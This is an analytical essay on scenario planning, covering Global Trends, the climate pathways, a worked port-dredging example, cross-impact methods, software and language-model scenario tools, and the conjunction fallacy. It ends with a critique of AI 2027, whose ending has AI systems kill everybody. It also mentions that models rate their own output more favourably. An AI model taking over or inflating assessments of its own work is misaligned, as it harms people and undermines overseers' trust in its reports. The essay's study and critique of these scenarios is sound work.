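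Most organisations cannot afford their own worldwide study, but they can use a public one. For more than two decades the best-known was *Global Trends*, a series from the National Intelligence Council, which advises the US government. The series began in 1997. According to QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, each report looked fifteen to twenty years ahead, and earlier ones identified the possibility of a global pandemic and increased migration. The 2017 edition drew on conversations with more than 2,500 people in over 35 countries, according to Intelligence Community News' *National Intelligence Council releases Global Trends report*. The latest edition Surf Wiki lists is *Global Trends 2040*, from March 2021.

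There may not be another Global Trends report. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, abolished the group that wrote the reports and rejected its draft of the next one. Her office, ODNI, alleged in its *Fact Sheet* that the draft broke professional standards to promote a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the reports had pursued a political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Reviving the series would be hard for a future administration, which would have to assemble a new team and a great deal of data in its first months. The intelligence agencies still publish a yearly survey of threats, but ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) deals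 mainly with the next year.

The closure is poor evidence on whether broad scenarios are useful, because the quarrel was about politics. But the report was written for everybody, so no particular decision-maker would miss it, and that may have made it easier to cancel.

Climate researchers have had more success with a general set. *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2013) proposed the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a small number of accounts of how population, economies, technology and institutions could develop over this century. Each pathway combines a storyline with figures for the world and its large regions. The pathways leave out climate change and new climate policies, even though this makes them somewhat less plausible, so that other researchers can add a level of warming or a policy and measure its effect.

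The framework is wide in scope, but it starts from the definite question of how hard it would be for a society to cut its emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a warmer climate. Both tasks are easy in one pathway, both are hard in another, only one is hard in each of two others, and the fifth pathway falls in between. O'Neill and colleagues planned for two stages. *Basic* pathways would contain only enough detail to tell them apart and to supply the main computer models. Researchers could then write *extended* versions for particular regions and sectors, treating the basic ones as "boundary conditions". The basic set would be ready sooner, and studies that shared its assumptions would be easier to compare.

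O'Neill and Carter, in *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework*, count more than 1,370 analyses that have used the pathways. Researchers extended them to Europe and then, with local stakeholders, to Iberia, Hungary and Scotland. The count measures use by researchers, not how many policies changed. Extending a global pathway can leave out forces that matter only locally. *Biodiversity and ecosystem services require IPBES to take novel approach to scenarios* warns that projecting changes in ecosystems from the global pathways may oversimplify how people and land affect each other in a particular place. A regional team therefore has to look for local uncertainties as well as add local detail to the global pathway.

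### Signs that the scope is wrong

A set of scenarios is probably too wide if every option looks equally good in all of them. Suppose the hospital board compares a large ward, a small ward and a partnership with a home-care firm in *Business Class* and *Prism*, Shell's two stories about globalisation. The board could argue for any of the three in either world, because neither story specifies who will pay for nursing. The planners should ask what would make the board regret each option, and rebuild the scenarios around the answers. But if one option comes out ahead in every scenario, that may be a real finding, as long as the scenarios include events that could have counted against it.

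A set of scenarios is too narrow if it only varies the official plan, for example by having the hospital group need 800, 900 or 1,000 beds. Rueda-Sabater calls such variations around a base case sensitivity analysis, which is useful but shares the base case's limitations. Fazer made a similar mistake when it first asked how far sales might fall, rather than what could happen in its markets to make them fall. The hospital planners could look for an assumption behind all three figures, such as the insurer's continued willingness to pay for hospital care, and ask what might end it.

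## Deciding how much detail to write

Once a team has chosen its scope, it has to decide how much detail to write within it. A good working test is to keep a detail only if it changes the value or ranking of an option, or gives the organisation something to watch for.

In this invented example, a port operator is deciding whether to dredge its approach channel so that the largest container ships can enter. Its planners are confident that trade in the region will grow by 3 per cent a year, which would make it about 80 per cent larger in twenty years. They write three specific scenarios, and trade grows at this rate in all of them, so the trend doesn't by itself settle whether to dredge. In the table, income means the extra fees from a deeper channel over its lifetime, in today's money.

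| Scenario | Trade growth | Income from dredging | Cost of dredging | Value of dredging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** The largest ships call at this port | 3% a year | €160 million | €90 million | +€70 million |
| **B.** A rival deep-water port takes them | 3% a year | €30 million | €90 million | −€60 million |
| **C.** A fuel rule moves carriers to methanol, which this port does not sell | 3% a year | €80 million | €90 million | −€10 million |

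The operator cannot decide whether to dredge from the trend alone. In B the extra containers still reach the region's shops, but they come through the rival's terminal. In C some large ships use the deeper channel, while others make their main call where they can refuel. Weighting the scenarios equally would not decide it either, because the three values add up to zero.

The planners can apply the test to a draft of scenario B. The draft says that the rival's berth is 17 metres deep and opens in 2031, that a pension fund is paying for it, and that the rival's chief executive once worked for the port. The depth should stay, because a shallow berth could not take the largest ships. The date should stay too, because a later opening would leave the port more years of fees, and because the operator can watch whether construction starts on time. The planners can cut the chief executive's career,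 and should keep the pension fund only if it explains something, such as how the rival can afford to charge low fees for ten years.

Planners can use the same test to decide how exact a number needs to be. In A, dredging pays as long as the operator receives a little over 56 per cent of the expected income. The decision is the same whether the income is €150 million or €170 million, so the planners should spend their time on what could push it below €90 million.

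The test's one weakness is that it covers only the options already on the list. The operator has choices besides dredging, and planners who cut every mention of methanol would be unlikely to think of selling it. It is safer to write freely at first and apply the test when editing.

### Precise numbers on the wrong variables

British energy planners often added precision where it was least useful. In *Energy scenario choices*, Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues compared twelve British scenario exercises from 1978 to 2002 with what happened. In 1995, for example, the Department of Trade and Industry combined three rates of economic growth (1.75, 2.25 and 2.75 per cent) with two oil prices ($10 and $20 a barrel). The department expected these six scenarios to cover the likely range of outcomes, but actual energy demand fell outside that range.

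In the 1980s and 1990s the government privatised the gas and electricity industries and opened their markets to competition, while much of Britain's heavy industry closed or moved abroad. None of the exercises from that time considered the market changes, and they barely mentioned the industrial ones. Growth rates and oil prices can be entered directly into a model, and Trutnevyte and colleagues wonder whether the modellers left privatisation out because their models couldn't easily represent it.

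This criticism is made with hindsight, and growth and fuel prices do affect how many power stations a country needs. Still, a minister who compared 2.25 with 2.75 per cent growth would have learned little about who would build the power stations or what they would burn. A cruder scenario, run without nuclear power by modellers at the University of Birmingham in 1982, was more informative. It was the only one of its time to anticipate the growing role of natural gas, which most planners then thought too valuable to burn in power stations. Gas later replaced much of the coal, though mainly because of air pollution, which was not the cause in the scenario.

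The port's planners would repeat the mistake if they spent a month refining 3 per cent growth into rates of 2.8, 3.1 and 3.4 per cent. Dredging would probably make money at all three rates in scenario A and lose money at all three in scenario B.

### Four ways to build a scenario

The kind of detail a team gets depends partly on how it builds its scenarios. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) catalogued 23 techniques in eight groups and found that most methods offer very little guidance on writing the story itself. They concentrate on the *kernel*, a short statement of what a scenario is about, and leave the team to add much of the rest.

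With the 2×2 matrix, planners build kernels from two uncertainties. The port's planners could ask whether the rival will build its terminal and whether the fuel rule will come into force. If neither happens, the result is A. The terminal alone gives B, and the rule alone gives C. The planners can leave out the fourth cell, where both happen, because once the rival has the largest ships, the fuel those ships use hardly affects the value of a deeper channel. They would need that cell if they were deciding whether to sell methanol. Bishop and colleagues think the matrix strikes the right balance between sophistication and ease of use for professionals, but they consider it almost impossible to capture the uncertainties of the future in two dimensions. The matrix also doesn't show why or when the rival would build.

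*Morphological analysis* allows more than two uncertainties. The planners list the possible states of each uncertainty in its own column, then make a scenario by taking one state from each column. Five columns of three states produce 243 combinations. The planners can remove many of these by listing pairs of states that cannot occur together. For example, the largest ships cannot call at the rival port if it has closed, and ruling out that one pair removes 27 combinations. Each remaining combination contains five facts, compared with two in a cell of the matrix, but it still lacks an order of events.

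*Cross-impact balance* checks whether the parts of such a snapshot support one another. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) explains the procedure. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. The planners then add up the scores that each state receives from the rest of the scenario. A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other state has a higher total than the one in the scenario.

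A planner can work through a small version for the port, without the fuel rule, by hand. In this table, the opposite of each column heading gets the same score with the sign reversed.

| If this is true | Rival opens terminal | Largest ships call here | Warehouses stay near the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival opens terminal | – | −3 | 0 |
| Rival shelves terminal | – | +2 | 0 |
| Largest ships call here | −1 | – | +2 |
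| Largest ships go elsewhere | +2 | – | −2 |
| Warehouses stay | 0 | +1 | – |
| Warehouses leave | 0 | −1 | – |

Suppose a manager proposes a comforting version of B, in which the rival opens its terminal but the largest ships still call here and the warehouses stay. For ships calling here, the terminal contributes −3 and the warehouses +1, which makes −2. Ships going elsewhere therefore score +2, and the manager's version fails. (The terminal fails too, by a smaller margin, because opening scores −1 and shelving +1.)

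The planners try again with the ships going elsewhere. The terminal now passes with +2, but staying scores −2 for the warehouses, so the planners change that factor to the warehouses leaving. The score for ships calling here then falls to −4, the score for going elsewhere rises to +4, and all three factors pass. Of the eight possible combinations, only this one and its opposite are consistent. They are fuller versions of B and A, respectively. The fuller B adds that the warehouses leave, which matters if the operator hopes to lease them land.

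Weimer-Jehle uses a larger example, in which five people influence one another's opinions and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only 2 of the 243 combinations are consistent. In *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer applied the method to emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had presented as equally plausible, and found that some were more consistent than others. The scenarios with the lowest emissions became much more consistent when she gave environmental policy a stronger influence. She recommended that scenario writers make policy an explicit factor rather than leaving it in the background, as the originals had.

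But the scores are only opinions, and a consistent scenario may never happen. Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone can validly estimate how every alternative affects every other. This kind of scoring belongs to a wider family of methods called cross-impact analysis. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from several industries, found no empirical studies of whether cross-impact analysis is accurate.

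To get an order of events, planners have to write a *causal chain*. *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* (Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, 2017) calls this stage the heart of the scenario process. The chain for C could begin when a regulator starts to fine ships for their emissions. Carriers order methanol-fuelled ships because the fines would cost them more than the new fuel. Shipyards deliver the ships three years later, and the carriers move their main calls to ports that sell methanol. This chain contains actors, reasons and a delay. The delay is useful because the operator would see the orders three years before it lost the calls.

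Planners can also write a chain of events backwards from its end. John Anderson of NASA asked engineers to imagine a one-day trip to Jupiter, then work out which technologies it would need and what each of those would need in turn, until they reached research they could begin soon. Whether planners work forwards or backwards, they have to choose one order for events that could happen in several different orders. Rowe and colleagues also report the objection that managers may wait for the events they have imagined and fail to notice others.

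### How many scenarios to keep

Each yes-or-no uncertainty doubles the number of scenarios, so two give four, five would give the port 32, and ten would give it 1,024. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) reports that workshops usually produce three to five scenarios. Shell has used pairs, such as *Business Class* and *Prism*.

Practitioners write two to five scenarios because each one adds work and people cannot compare many more, as Shell found with its six in 1972. Trutnevyte and colleagues cite the psychological finding that the average person can hold about five to nine things in working memory. A team that writes only one scenario has gone back to forecasting. In 1978 the British government published a single energy forecast and maintained that it covered "a wide range of possible futures".

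Three scenarios can fail in a different way if they are a best case, a worst case and something in between. Bishop and colleagues write that such sets were common about twenty years before their review, and that clients almost always chose the middle scenario. The port's scenario C also lies between A and B in value, but it has its own cause, the fuel rule, so it is not a compromise between them.

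The port's planners could reduce the 32 combinations to a few scenarios by grouping them by what they mean for the decision. If dredging loses money in twelve of them because the rival has the largest ships, one scenario can stand for all twelve. Combinations in which dredging loses money because of the fuel rule need a separate scenario, since the operator would have to watch for different events.

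### Polyscene

Software can search far more combinations than a workshop can. Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and his co-authors presented in October 2026, generates causal chains. An analyst first lists the possible actions, what each one requires and changes, what each actor wants, and which outcomes distinguish one scenario from another. The program then searches every sequence up to a maximum number of events. It rejects a sequence if an actor has no motive for an action or if a chance event leads to nothing else, and it returns one sequence for each outcome it can reach.

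The main trial covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as they stood on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can end at war or at peace, so there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible outcomes. With a limit of five events, the program reached eight of them. Five pairs went to war in at least one of these eight scenarios, and three of those pairs had actually fought by 1 January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine did not fight, nor did Russia and the United States. The ten pairs that the program left at peace did not go to war.

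Someone who picked five pairs at random would have included all three wars about once in 45 attempts. But the pairs were not equally likely to fight, since Iran was already hostile to both Israel and the United States in the starting data. The researchers also chose the six countries already knowing who had fought, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than a test. The stories were less accurate than the outcomes. For example, in the scenario where only Iran and the United States go to war, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites before Iran fired on an American base.

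A second trial, closer to the port's problem, concerned a European manufacturer whose parts come from Asia through the Suez Canal. The program found three outcomes, including container lines diverting to another route, as they did from December 2023. It missed the factory stoppages that followed, which mattered most to manufacturers. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin stopped production at European plants because parts and materials were late. In the model, a factory stops only after six events (a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock), but the program was limited to five. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that a higher limit could let the program reach the stoppages, but it still found only three outcomes when they allowed seven events.

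The program also added unnecessary details. Its scenario for the port of Baltimore correctly includes a blocked port and ships diverting to Virginia, as happened in 2024, but it adds a surge in demand, an inflated order and a surcharge that no source records. A planner would have to cut these by hand. The program can only use actions that someone has listed, so it could not predict that the carrier Maersk would move cargo across Panama by rail when drought restricted the canal.

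### Scenarios from language models

Language models don't need a list of actions, and they write readable prose. A few months after ChatGPT's release, *AI-assisted scenario generation for strategic planning* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2023) discussed how planners might use it.

Newer models can produce very large numbers of scenarios. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) used a model to generate 8,356 scenarios about the risks of AI agents at work. Forty-five workers each rated ten scenarios about their own kind of job. This covered only a small part of the collection, so a second model rated all of it. That model came from a different company because models tend to score their own output more favourably. Another model then rated 370 of the scenarios again, and the two rarely gave exactly the same score on the five-point scale. A team that uses a model to check its scenarios should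 therefore not rely on one model's ratings.

Consistency is especially hard to judge because a story can read smoothly while its parts contradict one another. Abdelwahed and colleagues say that stories by language models often have this problem. The study they cite is from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Planners still cannot assume that a well-written draft is consistent.

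One remedy is to have the model fill in a cross-impact matrix before anyone writes a story. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a single model play five experts on Germany's energy system up to 2050. The simulated experts chose fifteen factors with three states each, which requires 1,890 scores. Transcripts of their arguments about the scores run to more than 250,000 words, so a reader can look up the reason for any score, which is rarely possible after a human workshop. But Ross and Ross warn that a combination of states can pass the matrix check without making a coherent story. Agreement among five characters played by one model is also weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

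How far to trust a draft may depend on its subject. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) examined how models reasoned about the early stages of that year's conflict in the Middle East when given only what was known at each moment. The models were generally more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics with many actors. If the same holds for the port, a model would be more useful for tracing the costs of methanol than for guessing whether the rival's government will pay for a terminal.

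The people who will use the scenarios also need to feel that the results are theirs. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues therefore designed a workshop where participants used AI to create their own scenarios about recycling in the Swedish municipality of Borås. OECD OPSI's *instant scenarios*, a guide to drafting scenarios with AI, warns that "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you" and is meant only for experienced practitioners.

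### Colour in place of causes

People and language models can both write a vivid scenario that explains nothing. The risk is greatest in scenarios that describe a day in someone's life, because they can show a future without explaining how it came about. B written this way might begin in 2036, with a crane driver arriving at an empty quay in the fog. She walks past a shuttered canteen and looks at a photograph of the rival's new terminal, where three huge ships are unloading under floodlights. A board member might remember this scene for years without learning from it whether dredging would have kept the ships.

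A plainer version could say that carriers save a day on each voyage by unloading at the rival's terminal, because it is beside a railway, and that three of them signed ten-year contracts before it opened. The board can check each of these details. If the carriers chose the rival for its railway, a deeper channel will not bring them back, and the operator might do better to improve its own rail link. If they chose it only for its deep water, dredging before they signed might have kept them, and the planners would have to recalculate the €60 million loss.

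## Why detail makes a story seem likelier, and how to correct for it

The plainer version of scenario B gives the port's board several claims to check, but each claim is one more way for the story to be wrong. Suppose the rival port wins the largest ships in five steps: a regulator approves its terminal, a pension fund pays for it, builders finish by 2031, a railway reaches the quay, and three carriers sign ten-year contracts. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the step before it has happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent. With ten such steps, the probability would fall to about 11 per cent.

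Under the *conjunction rule*, two events together cannot be more probable than either alone, because every future that contains both also contains each one. So P(A and B) ≤ P(A), whether or not the events affect each other. People who judge the combination more probable than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy, and a good story makes this mistake easy to make.

### Forecasters and the conjunction fallacy

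*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. Relations could also be suspended without an invasion, yet the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

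| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet diplomatic break | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The flood estimates came from 245 students, half of whom saw each version.

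Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. A forecaster might think that an invasion of Poland would have a 20 per cent chance of leading to a diplomatic break. If the invasion had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of both would be 0.2 per cent, but the forecaster starts from 20 per cent and doesn't lower it enough.

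Because different people answered the two questions, the results do not show which figure was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have guessed too high, or those who read only about a diplomatic break may have guessed too low because they did not think of anything that could cause one. In that case, a scenario would have shown them a cause they had missed, which is one reason planners write scenarios.

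*A Computational Theory of Subjective Probability* (2014) goes further and defends the supposedly fallacious answers to Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, which describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. In the original study, 85 per cent of 142 students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. In the later study, people who read that Linda was both put the chance that she was single at 64 per cent, against 47 per cent in the comparison group. The extra detail had changed their picture of her, and the paper argues that such updating is reasonable when people are unsure what sort of case they are dealing with.

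This defence partly works for a reader who learns something from a story. Someone who had never considered that an earthquake could cause a deadly flood may reasonably raise their estimate for the two happening together. But their estimate for a deadly flood from any cause must then be at least as high. People who were given the Linda problem saw both statements and still ranked the narrower one as more likely.

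The details that most raise a story's apparent probability are the ones a planner most wants to keep. Tversky and Kahneman gave 171 students a description of a businessman under police investigation. Half considered whether he had killed an employee, and 23 per cent of them ranked this as more likely than drug addiction. The others considered whether he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50 per cent ranked that above drug addiction. They found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and does not come to mind at once. A planner would call such a motive a useful causal detail. So cutting the fog and the shuttered canteen from scenario B will not remove the bias, because the railway and the ten-year contracts remain.

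Subject expertise offers little protection either. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. In 91 per cent of direct comparisons, the physicians ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone.

### Support theory and Tetlock's experts

Tversky later worked with Derek Koehler on a more general account, *support theory*, which they published in 1994. It assumes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description brings some evidence to mind, called its support. The judged probability of A as against B is A's share of the total:

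P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A description that spells out the different ways something could happen usually gets more support than one that leaves them implicit. Suppose a board member gives "the largest ships leave" a support of 2 and "they stay" a support of 8, so that leaving seems 20 per cent likely. A planner then divides leaving into three possible causes: the rival's terminal, a merger of carriers, and a fuel rule. If the board member gives these supports of 2, 1 and 1, leaving now has 4 against 8 and seems 33 per cent likely, although nothing about the port has changed.

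Psychologists call this pattern *subadditivity*. People's estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and according to *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method and to Suggest Corrections* (2013), the excess typically grows as the divisions become finer. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) offers a rival explanation, showing that random errors of memory would produce the same result in people who otherwise reason correctly. If people misread each remembered case with probability *d*, their average estimate of an event with true probability *P* is P(1 − 2d) + d. With *d* at 5 per cent, an event with a true probability of 20 per cent gets an estimate of 23 per cent. If the event is divided into four equally likely parts, each gets 9.5 per cent, for a total of 38 per cent. The formula also predicts that estimates for an event and its opposite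 will add up to 100 per cent on average, as they do in experiments. Under either explanation, a planner who divides one outcome into several stories and adds up their estimated probabilities risks overestimating how likely the outcome is.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this effect in experts. His 2005 book on expert political judgement describes scenario exercises in which specialists considered the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the experts rated every outcome as more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158 per cent.

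The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that then did not happen. Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better. In this exercise the foxes did worst, particularly on subjects they specialised in, presumably because a fox who knows Canada well, for example, can think of a convincing next step for almost any story about it. The hedgehogs dismissed the odd possibilities, and their forecasts stayed more accurate.

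The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the total. Canada held together, but Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by only about one percentage point, so an expert who had thought a break-up fairly likely was not obviously foolish, whereas a total of 158 per cent is wrong whatever happened. A planner cannot correct the estimates just by scaling them all down, which would turn a 40 per cent chance into 25 per cent. Scaling assumes that every estimate was inflated by the same proportion, but the best-told stories probably gained most.

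### Morgan and Keith on the range of futures

Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, argued in 2008 that detailed storylines are more likely to cause overconfidence than to reduce it, even though companies often hire scenario consultants to reduce it. People find a scenario more probable as its storyline grows more detailed. In one study Morgan and Keith cite, lawyers gave higher probabilities to the possible results of a trial when the description was more detailed. Detail also makes it harder for people to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. A board that has read about the rival's terminal may forget that ships could also leave because of a merger.

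Tetlock's experts, by contrast, took too many futures seriously, probably because they considered more stories. They explored one contingency after another, and each came to seem likelier in turn. Readers of a typical scenario set see only three or four polished stories, so only those can come to seem likelier.

Morgan and Keith also point to a long record of energy projections whose ranges were too narrow. Morgan's later talk *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System* describes how the US Energy Information Administration kept bringing forward the year in which it expected China to overtake the United States in energy use. China did so even sooner. But most of these projections were single-line forecasts without a story, and the British government's six energy scenarios of 1995 failed to cover what happened even though they had hardly any narrative. Storylines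 therefore cannot be the only source of overconfidence, and the case against storylines specifically rests mainly on laboratory studies of judgement.

### A story that stands for a family of futures

Scenario planners can answer that B represents every future in which the largest ships go to a rival and dredging loses money, and that nobody expects it to happen exactly as written. The terminal might open in 2033, a government might pay for it instead of a pension fund, and the carriers might sign for twelve years. The exact story could have a probability of 1 per cent and the whole family of futures 35 per cent, and the board needs to know only about the family. Morgan makes a compatible point in his slides when he notes that one can attach probabilities to regions of possible futures but not to single lines through them.

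The reply answers the complaint that a detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong, but it does less to correct the psychological effect of detail. Board members read a story about one terminal and judge the whole family of futures by it. A gripping story can make the family seem larger than it is, and a single unconvincing detail can make it seem smaller. For example, a director who doubts that a pension fund would invest may dismiss every future in which a rival takes the ships.

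Which futures belong to the family also depends on the decision the board is making. When it decides whether to dredge, it can treat all the futures in B alike. If it considers improving its own rail link, it has to separate the futures in which carriers left for the rival's railway from those in which they left for deeper water. Some futures, such as one in which regional trade halves, belong to no scenario in the set, and the board can't tell from the family reply how many of these there are.

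The board may also need to know roughly how probable each family is. Dredging gains €70 million in A and loses €60 million in B, so the decision depends on whether A's probability is above the break-even probability. Morgan suggests working backwards from the decision to find out whether a prediction is needed. If no plausible change in the prediction would alter the decision, planners don't need one. If a change would alter it and nobody can predict precisely enough, planners should look for an option that works in many futures or that they can take in stages.

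### The dispute over probabilities

Climate researchers have argued about whether to assign probabilities to such families of scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say how likely any of them was. A year later it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that governments could not judge the danger from such a range without some idea whether 5.8°C was as likely as 3°C. He argued that if the experts gave no probabilities, users would make up their own with less knowledge.

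Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They wrote that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, but nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. Emissions depend on choices people have not yet made, some of which will be responses to the scenarios. A probability from a panel of experts would therefore be only an opinion, even though it would look like knowledge.

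They disagreed partly about what a probability is. Schneider accepted a well-informed degree of belief, as a bookmaker does, while Grübler and Nakicenovic wanted something closer to a measured frequency. Their worry about false precision is reasonable, given how easily Tetlock's experts gave probabilities totalling 158 per cent. But the later history of one emissions pathway supports Schneider's prediction about users.

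RCP8.5 is the highest of four pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011. The number means that in 2100, greenhouse gases and other human influences would trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. The pathway lies near the top of the range that researchers had published for a world without climate policy, and it came with no probability. It was convenient for research because strong warming is easy to distinguish from natural variation in the weather. Many scientists and journalists came to call it "business as usual", so readers could take its effects for what would happen unless governments acted.

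In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, again in *Nature*, asked their colleagues to stop using the label. They pointed out that reaching RCP8.5 would generally take a fivefold increase in world coal use by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year, arguing that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed very close to it. Their point is relevant to the next few decades but does little to make the coal boom plausible. RCP8.5 remains useful for testing whether a sea wall would survive severe warming, but an engineer who treats it as the expected future may build the wall too high and leave less money for other defences.

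Most people who misread RCP8.5 as a likely future had seen a curve on a chart, not a story. The precise figures and the lack of a stated probability were enough to mislead them. Even a rough label, such as "unlikely, but included as a severe test", would have helped prevent that mistake.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is one of the most specific scenarios of recent years. It describes almost month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds an artificial intelligence far beyond human ability. The story has one ending in which the company slows down and another in which it races on and the machines kill everybody by mid-2030. The US vice president, JD Vance, said he had read the scenario.

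The authors chose this form because they thought claims about the future were often "frustratingly vague" and wanted to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, even though that meant depicting only one of many possible futures. Writing out the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Concrete predictions would also let people check years later who had been right. They wrote the story one period at a time, threw away the first complete version and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

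*AI 2027* calls itself a scenario, but its stated goal is predictive accuracy, which makes it closer to a forecast in the form of a story. The year in its title was easy to misread. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their modal, or most likely, year for the arrival of human-level AI. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50 per cent chance, were somewhat later. The median can be later than the mode when the later possibilities stretch over decades. If 2027 has a 20 per cent chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the best single guess but has an 80 per cent chance of being wrong.

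In January 2026, after the team had published longer estimates, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* treated the story's dates as a schedule. It also quoted a post on X by the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published the story and were now a bit longer still.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus invoked the conjunction fallacy as part of his criticism, comparing readers of the story to the people who misjudged Linda. He also complained that the story gave no probabilities for other scenarios. He calculated that if the dark ending needs eight independent things to happen, each with a 5 per cent chance, which he considered generous, its probability is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion.

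Marcus is right that a vivid story should be considered alongside other stories. His multiplication of the steps' probabilities is less convincing, because the steps are not independent. A company whose AI has learned to do research is much more likely to take the next step than one whose AI has not, so each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it. If each of eight steps had a conditional probability of 80 per cent, the whole sequence would have a probability of 17 per cent. An analyst can also make any event look very unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and ignoring the other ways it could happen, an error that forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy. Marcus writes that a missed step would move the timeline back, in which case the story would be wrong about its dates but the outcome could still arrive later.

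Something like this has since happened to the step Marcus examined most closely. In the story, AI agents are great at helping with AI research by late 2025, which he seriously doubted. At the end of that year, agents were helping a good deal with programming and less with the rest of research. By November 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

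The lack of alternatives was partly intentional. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes Scott Alexander, who turned the team's research into a readable story, as hoping to be detailed enough that people would object and "write their own thing". Lunt thought the predictions were far off and published a rival set. The team also planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. This can produce a varied set, but only readers who look for the alternatives will see them. Everyone else has one story and a second ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

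The specific predictions did make grading possible. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the team's own assessment from February 2026.

| | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
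| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The team estimated overall progress on its quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on course. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the figure to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also recorded a clear miss, since the Chinese government recognises the importance of AI in mid-2026 in the story and merges the country's AI projects, but this did not seem to have happened.

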